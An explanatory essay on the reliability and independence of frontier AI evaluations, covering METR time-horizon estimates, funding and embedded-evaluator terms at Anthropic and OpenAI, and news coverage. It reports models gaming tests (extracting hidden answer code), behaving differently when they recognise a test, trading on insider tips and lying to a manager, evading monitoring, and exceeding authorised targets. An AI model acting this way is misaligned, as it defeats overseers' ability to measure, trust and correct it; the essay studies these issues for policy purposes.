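All these figures hold only if the trials resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Someone trying to get round a safeguard will look for requests unlike the ones the testers tried, and running more trials of the same kind won't fix that. How much this matters depends on the harm. A 3% rate of rude replies might be tolerable in a customer service product, but the same rate of useful help with a biological weapon would be unacceptable anywhere.

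### One model, three scores

The time horizon, the measure behind METR's chart of task lengths, is harder to interpret than a count of refusals. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran each model on the same set, and estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

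In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, but it also published the results under two other scoring rules.

A hypothetical law might require extra security for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. The time-horizon estimates are METR's.

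| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Result under the 40-hour law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No extra security |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Extra security |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Extra security |

The verdict depends on how attempts in which the model cheats are scored, which few legislators would think to specify. One reason to count them as failures is that a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But a model that gets around its test environment has shown an ability that a security rule ought to cover, which is a reason to count them as successes. Discarding the attempts is a compromise, but it left METR without any data for several of the most informative long tasks.

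Besides the scoring rule, the law would have to specify who has the burden of proof. Under METR's normal rule, the interval reaches 40 hours, so a developer who had to prove that its model was below the threshold would have a borderline case. If a regulator had to prove that the model was above the threshold, even the 71-hour estimate would be insufficient, because its interval starts at 13 hours.

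METR called none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't far beyond other leading models and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An expert body with some discretion could act on a judgement like that, but a court couldn't if all it had was the number 40.

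The threshold would have been easy to apply about seven months earlier. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That interval is wide, but all of it is far below 40 hours. Numerical thresholds are hardest to apply to models close to them, which are the models officials most need an answer about.

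The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect very different gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislator who doubles a time-horizon threshold may be relaxing the rule a lot or hardly at all, depending on the original threshold.

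### When a model recognises the test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This matters most for propensity evaluations, which are supposed to predict ordinary behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized", so a tester who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss some of it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

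The usual concern is that models behave better when they think they are being watched, and there is some evidence that they do. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the experiment also weakened its defence against misuse.

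An OpenAI study found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) used a safety test to measure whether six models heed warnings they come across during a long task. All six did worse in the test than in similar situations in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

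Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Many models had misidentified that purpose. Some treated the warnings as a trick they were supposed to ignore, like malicious instructions an attacker hides in a document. Models that made this mistake succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for those that identified the purpose correctly. The study covered only six models, and its tests only approximately matched real use, so officials shouldn't rely much on the exact size of the gap. But they also can't just assume that tests overstate how well models perform and lower every score.

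OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. According to Infobae, models can sometimes tell that these are tests too, if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

Recognition also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

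### Ngo's criteria for a useful evaluation

The AI researcher Richard Ngo judges ideas for evaluations by four criteria, and often sees proposals that fail all of them:

- Testers can measure the ability rigorously, with few arbitrary choices.
- The score is informative over a wide range, and not only near one pass mark.
- The ability is clearly worrying, as hacking and deception are.
- The result would prompt a useful response.

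The test on the 40 machines supports the purchasing decision fairly well. Its results are clear, since the model either recovers a hidden line or doesn't. It measures hacking ability, which most people worry about, and the purchasing rule from earlier in the example calls for safeguards when a model scores above 50%. The test does less well on range, because it can no longer separate models once they all score close to 100%.

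Ngo's larger worry is that precise figures make guesses look objective. He thinks most forecasts of AI risk contain so many adjustable assumptions that an analyst can get almost any answer, and he fears that safety evaluations will go the same way. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily this could happen, since one adjustable choice changed it by a factor of more than 20. METR avoided the problem by publishing all three figures and endorsing none, but that only helps if people who repeat a figure in a headline or a contract keep the caveat.

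Even a carefully measured score may be hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in real ability or almost none. If so, a score of 50% on the practice machines doesn't mark any particular change in ability, and officials should defend the threshold as a policy choice.

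Ngo gave a test for automating AI research as an example of one that fails to worry most people. He expected it to alarm only those who already feared catastrophe. One reply was that many people dismiss such fears as science fiction and would take them more seriously if AI began to do AI research. Events in November 2026 give this reply some support. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the study set off fears of runaway self-improvement.

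The same study does badly on rigour, which Ngo puts first. Its interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but someone who preferred the low end of the interval could easily disagree. The abilities that matter most may be among the hardest to measure well, and a regulator who insisted on all four criteria would have to ignore some of those abilities.

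### Whether tests improve with use

Defenders of evaluations answer much of this by saying that methods improve because people use them, and there are good examples from the last two years. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It also increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It later published a correction to a modelling error.

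Evaluators also criticise one another. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. They objected to anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions, vague definitions and exaggerated findings. The blogger harrymayne1 argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that money and researchers may go to the wrong problem if a test can't distinguish a malicious model from one that is following its instructions too literally. He accepts that frightening demonstrations probably attract more resources than they misdirect, but thinks they damage the field's credibility and make progress harder to measure.

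But the models are improving too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated" only weeks after its release, and by June METR couldn't get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has also asked models to design new evaluations, but so far its staff have judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

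So practice does produce better tests, as supporters of evaluations expect, but it hasn't yet produced them fast enough to maintain the lasting, reliable measure of the most capable models that a fixed legal threshold would need.

### Decisions that present tests can and can't support

Current tests can support a decision to add precautions. If a model breaks into 26 practice machines, an agency can restrict access to it without estimating its hidden abilities, because better elicitation would only strengthen the case. Sometimes the agency will be wrong, perhaps because the model found leaked answers, but the mistake will cause some delay and expense, and the agency can lift the restriction. A precaution as drastic as halting development needs stronger evidence, including a check that the successes were genuine and that the task resembles the real danger.

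Tests can also support some comparisons. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5 for the threats it had studied, and a wide interval did little to weaken such a modest claim. But a comparison is only as reliable as the judgement about the earlier model, and many small, approved steps can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed.

A claim that a model gives criminals no significant help is harder to support. Barnett and Thiergart think tests could establish this in principle, if evaluators were better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. That usually requires developers to keep the model from being stolen and to give evaluators access that attackers don't have, which developers may not grant. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, attackers can do nearly everything evaluators can. Barnett and Thiergart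 believe current evaluations fall well short of these conditions.

No current test can justify declaring a model safe, or granting a company a safe harbour for a low score alone. After a clean result, an official can honestly certify only that particular testers, with a stated level of access and amount of time, failed to make the model do a particular thing.

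## Who pays the evaluator, grants access and controls publication?

A developer can limit what testers can honestly certify by restricting what they see and what they may report. Money, access and permission to publish can come from different sources. Suppose the tester with the 40 practice machines is funded entirely by donations. She still needs a copy of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. If her contract also requires the developer to approve her report, the public may never learn that the model broke into 26 of the machines.

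### Five sources of money

Evaluating AI agents has become expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that running several agents through one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. That doesn't include the work of the engineers who build and maintain the tests.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments from donors in six months. CNBC put its figure for 2024 at $13.6 million. The two numbers may not be directly comparable, since donors can spread a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. CNBC also reported that Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, had raised $40 million from investors in one funding round.

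Money may no longer be METR's main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money raised. METR used to think that developers' reluctance to grant access and share information held it back more than a lack of staff or expertise did.

There are five main ways to pay for this work, and each can go wrong in its own way.

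| Who pays | What speaks for it | A sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company creating the risk bears the cost, and money is available at once | Evaluators who publish criticism lose the next contract to a gentler firm |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator can turn down a developer's terms | Evaluators avoid subjects that would embarrass a large donor |
| The state | A legislature can add a legal right of access to the budget | Money or staff disappear after an unwelcome report or a change of government |
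| An industry levy | Developers pay, but none of them can punish its own evaluator | The industry bargains over the levy and gets quicker or milder tests in return |
| An insurer | The payer loses money if a test misses a danger | Tests cover the losses in the policy and ignore disasters too large to insure |

The developer's power comes mostly from choosing the evaluator. A company that pays into a common fund and has to accept whichever evaluator the fund assigns has little influence over the result. Anthropic seems to agree in principle. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 proposed that funding for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or state sources, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

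A levy has problems of its own. American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and the agency has accepted targets for how quickly it reviews their applications. The money paid for more reviewers, but critics have long complained that the fees also made the agency treat companies as customers.

Philanthropy can pay for tests that nobody would buy, though often only for a short time. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, said that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It expected grants to range from $0.2 million to $5 million and last six months to two years. An evaluator with such a grant may have to plan for renewal before it publishes its first major report.

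Insurers already fund good tests of cars. American car insurers support the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the ratings. Crashes are common enough for insurers to know what they cost. The institute can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. An AI evaluator can buy access to a public model in a similar way, but it can't buy an unreleased model or the company's training records. An insurer would have to make access to those a condition of the policy.

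### Donors who own shares

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, makes a harsher version of Leicht's complaint that the same funders support evaluators and the groups lobbying for evaluations. In a social media post, he says that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass says the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He also says that the foundation is the dominant funder of a network that includes METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism. He concludes that METR can't afford to harm Anthropic, and that the network sells both the alarm about AI and the remedy.

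These figures come from Bass's own "audit" and need independent confirmation. But AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, because METR could still take funding from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company.

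Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's supporters as individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also received support in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many donors. So the first question is how much of METR's budget comes from people or foundations with large holdings in AI companies, which a list of donors and amounts would answer.

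Even if the share turned out to be large, Bass would still need to show that it affects the reports. His theory makes this hard to test, because a mild report would protect Anthropic's shares and an alarming one would increase demand for evaluators, so either result fits. Comparing how METR treats Anthropic with how it treats Anthropic's rivals would be more informative. In March 2026, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found several. Neither exercise suggests favouritism, though two are too few to rule it out.

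The charge about lobbying is harder to dismiss, though it needn't involve corruption. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous has good reason to fund both tests and campaigns for compulsory tests, just as a cancer charity might fund screening research and lobby for screening programmes. But a legislator may hear from an evaluator, a think tank and a campaign group and count them as three independent sources when one donor supports them all. Each group can fix this by naming its main funders whenever it gives evidence.

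For-profit evaluators have a more ordinary interest in compulsory testing, because it would bring them customers. Replacing philanthropic money with commercial money would therefore swap one conflict of interest for another.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its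 terms the next day.

Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's six-person team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about sharing architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the assessment needs them. The team also has to keep its work from other METR researchers, including those with separate projects at Anthropic.

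Anthropic can't veto METR's publications on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR has the best terms of any Anthropic evaluator. Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly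 dispute.

Companies have some reason to fear leaks, because an organisation that holds secrets from several leading developers is an obvious target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed that they had reached no sensitive information in either case.

In its November report on the speed of research at Anthropic, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". According to thezvi, these included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. How a company speeds up its research is commercially sensitive, but it is also central to judging whether AI progress could run out of control. So even a narrow category of trade secrets can cover much of the most useful evidence. METR could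 tell readers that findings were missing, but readers had to take its conclusions on those points on trust.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic chose a commercial evaluator before it reached terms with METR. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Their combined investment would average about $200 million every six months, nearly three times what METR raised in half a year of fundraising.

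Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the "importance and urgency of this work". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that other sources of funding would be better. METR, by contrast, was to use its own funding. Anthropic also acknowledged a lack of standards for what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report it.

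Tom's Guide noted that the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture advises businesses on which AI to use. If its evaluators found Claude unsafe, that could damage Accenture's own sales.

On the day of the announcement, a group of evaluators published an open letter on what independence requires. More than 100 AI researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They said that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and its pay should never depend on its findings. The joint business group appears to breach the condition on other business, unless the sums are too small to count as significant. There is no sign that Accenture's pay depends on its findings.

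Tom's Hardware reports that critics of private auditors cite similar conflicts of interest in accounting, and that some think only state regulation would be adequate. The best-known case is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

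Accenture is far too large to depend on one client's evaluation fees, and it knows how businesses use AI. The deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can test rivals' models and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. An official could reasonably treat Accenture's work as a way for Anthropic to improve its own testing, but shouldn't count it as an independent check while the joint business continues.

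### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI's first agreements, in November, gave less than Altman had promised. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

The terms for Apollo Research are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. That breaks down into four questions:

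- Does training reward this behaviour?
- Can tests provoke it?
- Has it happened while OpenAI used the models internally?
- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

Apollo can see only what is relevant to agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

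Apollo will publish two reports. Under the rules as thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not learn that monitoring had been off for a week.

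This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, and some protection of that kind is reasonable. But the rule also gives employees less reason to risk speaking up. At Anthropic, METR's team can approach staff more freely, though customer data and privileged documents are off limits there too.

The other three assessors are Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and test versions of the model saved during training. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so thezvi compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale would have breached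 the open letter's condition on ownership.

Thezvi welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes it will lead to wider access, and Apollo also calls it a first step. The terms of the next agreement, after Apollo's four months, will show whether OpenAI intends to widen access.

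### What an embedded evaluator can check

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had already argued that external evaluators need to work inside the company. It gives three reasons why testing only the finished model misses some of the main risks. A model can cause serious harm while the developer is still using it internally, perhaps by interfering with the training of its successor. Some risks depend on how the company behaves, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do after a warning. And models can recognise when they are being tested, so a good result at the end of development is hard to interpret.

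Apollo says that a final test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit if developers accepted its argument, because few organisations could do the embedded work. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities that no test of a released model would have exposed, because they were in a system for watching agents inside the company.

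The main objection is that even an insider may be unable to check what a company tells her. METR acknowledged this problem in its earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and said its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

Dependence on the company can also affect what an evaluator writes. In its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR tried not to invite prominent comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR admitted in a footnote that the companies could leave the process silently at any time, that it set a "relatively high bar" for disputing redactions, and that it held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions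 and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. METR deserves credit for its candour, but readers still can't tell which criticisms it left out.

Embedding reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a manager tells an embedded evaluator that a monitor was running, she may be able to look at the logs or ask the engineer who maintains it. To mislead her, the company would have to mislead its own staff or get several of them to lie. That is harder than giving a false answer on a questionnaire, but the company could still hide a whole project from her.

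The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 let evaluators state how much they could verify. In the example of the 40 practice machines, an auditor at the lowest level might accept the developer's word that the model she tested is the one customers use. In a more demanding audit, she would compare the two models directly. At the highest level, her audit would have to remain reliable even if the developer had prepared a fake model and false records for her. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond the lowest level, but the published terms include nothing that would let it rule out such deliberate deception. An official who reads that a company has embedded evaluators should ask which of these checks they carried out.

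Evaluators also need rules to protect their own judgement, because people who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to see things as the company does. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. That rule covers shares, but not friendships or hopes of a job there. Rotating the team would help, but it would also remove people who have learned how the company works.

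Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around trying to verify or disprove developers' own safety claims. This would make it easier to notice when a company refuses access. If a company claims that its monitors cover all internal use and then withholds one team's records, the evaluator can report that she couldn't verify the claim. If she had a vaguer assignment to "assess safety", the company could more easily say that the records were outside her remit.

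### Access that a bank can't revoke

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, and the examiners try to spot dangerous ones before they hurt the public. Clubic reports that Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect.

The biggest difference between bank examinations and AI evaluations is who can end them. American law gives bank examiners the right to inspect a bank's books and question its staff. The bank can't choose a friendlier agency for this year's inspection or cancel the next one after a harsh report. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, and no law obliges them to do so again. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, gets most of its budget from fees it charges them, but individual banks can't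 bargain over the supervision they pay for.

Bank examiners see commercial information that would be very valuable to a rival, and an examiner who leaks it can face criminal charges. A law could put similar confidentiality duties on AI evaluators, which would weaken the case for withholding a model's architecture from them.

METR can publish its reports, whereas bank supervisors' examination reports are normally confidential. But supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, so they don't need the public's help. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its influence comes almost entirely from what it publishes. A redaction can therefore take away much of METR's power, even if it would hardly matter to a bank supervisor.

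Legal access doesn't guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

A voluntary scheme can still borrow parts of this model. A developer could sign an agreement for several years instead of four months and let a third party choose the evaluator. It would keep the power to end access early, but it could promise to announce that decision publicly and give its reasons.

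## How are results read in the news and by the public?

Evaluators who can't order a developer to change anything depend on readers, and most readers see a test result only as one number in a news story. They may misread it by assuming the model is safe because it was tested, or by dismissing a warning as a false alarm because nothing bad seems to have followed.

### The certificate and the false alarm

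Suppose a government institute runs the test on the 40 practice machines, and a newspaper reports that "the government tested the model before its release". That sentence would be true whether the model broke into none of the machines, 26 or all 40. Many readers would still find it reassuring, because they would expect officials to stop a release after a bad result.

If Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a model and publishes nothing, readers can't infer that it approved the model. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under the institute's former name, explains that AISI isn't responsible for developers' release decisions, keeps its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results. AISI has since written that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

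The opposite misreading appears in Leicht's o1 example, where opponents of a law argue that evaluators worried about a model and no harm followed. How much the absence of harm counts against a warning depends on how likely the warning implied harm was over that period. Suppose a reader thinks a warning is as likely to be sound as baseless. If a sound warning would mean a 5% chance of a serious incident within a year, a year without one should lower her confidence that the warning was sound only from 50% to about 49%. If it would mean an 80% chance, her confidence should fall to about 17%. Unless evaluators give some idea of how likely the harm is, and how soon, readers can't tell how much a year without an incident should count.

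Harm can also go unnoticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company found that its Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations, the first time in April. Until then, anyone counting incidents would have thought Anthropic's tests had harmed nobody.

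### "The model did it" and "it was told to"

People can interpret many results in two ways, depending on whether they focus on what the model did or on the conditions under which it acted. AISI showed two examples to politicians and officials at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

In METR's demonstration, testers instructed an AI agent to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but couldn't finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. In Apollo Research's demonstration, a model managed a fictional company's investments. It knew insider trading was illegal. One simulated colleague told it the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the shares 70% of the time, and often lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information.

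METR's and Apollo's results are evidence of different things, though a newspaper could report both under the headline "AI turns to crime". METR told its agent what to do, but criminals can give a model the same instruction, so this doesn't weaken a claim about misuse. A better objection is that the agent didn't complete the task. Nobody told Apollo's model to trade on the tip or to lie, although the researchers had designed the situation to put it under pressure. AISI warned that this was a single example and didn't show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

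News coverage can easily leave out the conditions of a test. In 2026, a headline in The Next Web described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight". OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". The headline may also draw on other OpenAI material, but someone who read only the headline wouldn't know that the model had been asked to evade monitoring in these tests.

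The same article makes the opposite complaint about reports that Claude "hacked" three companies. Anthropic's models were doing an assigned hacking exercise and had been told the network was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This context matters a great deal for judging what the models intended, though it makes little difference to the three organisations.

### Why alarming abilities make the news

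Suppose the testers with the 40 machines publish two findings on the same day. With its safeguards removed, the model broke into 26 machines. In ordinary use, it tried to enter systems without permission in 0.3% of sessions, down from 0.5% for the previous model. The finding about ordinary use may be a better guide to the risk the public faces, but the break-ins make a much more striking headline.

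Leicht suggests that news coverage of propensity results can distinguish, at best, between saying that a model "could", "can" or "will" do something. Most of the work in a careful propensity evaluation concerns finer distinctions. An evaluator who needs attention, perhaps to attract donors, therefore has a reason to look for a striking ability.

Developers can gain from the same headlines. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that high scores help AI companies win customers and sometimes recruit engineers. OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, in the first paragraph of its Astra post. Further down, it explained that Astra's hacking abilities met the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

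Propensity results do appear in announcements when they are favourable. OpenAI also reported near the top of its post that the previous model, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test, while Astra never did. OpenAI disclosed the less welcome finding about monitoring too, but much later in the post, and a journalist on a deadline may read only the beginning.

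### METR's chart in the press

News summaries can omit details that readers need to interpret a result, as happened with METR's chart of task lengths. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Business Standard wrote that the length of tasks AI systems could "autonomously complete" had doubled about every seven months. That sentence leaves out the 50% success rate and the fact that most of the tasks involve programming.

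Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, wrote that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. METR's original long-run figure was six to seven months. Growth then sped up, with horizons rising about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, or doubling every three and a half months. Newsroom America seems to have attributed the recent pace to the original chart.

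METR's staff have tried to correct such mistakes. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were over-interpreting the chart in several ways, a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes. In a January note by one of the chart's main authors, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, since some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The note and the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* address these misreadings:

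| Misreading | METR's correction |
|---|---|
| A model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours | The two hours are a person's working time, and models usually finish much faster |
| It has an even chance on every two-hour task | On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest |
| It can do two hours of any computer work | Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that depend on seeing and using a screen |
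| An eight-hour horizon means AI can do anyone's job for a day | The tasks are self-contained and well specified, more like work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee |
| A slightly higher point on the chart means a better model | Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

The METR note still defends its estimate of the rate of growth, which it treats as more important than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports that estimate. It allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blogger couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled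 people, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

Reporters can rely more on the trend than on the newest model's figure, as long as they present it as a trend in test results. According to rameznaam, the length of real tasks that AI inside OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

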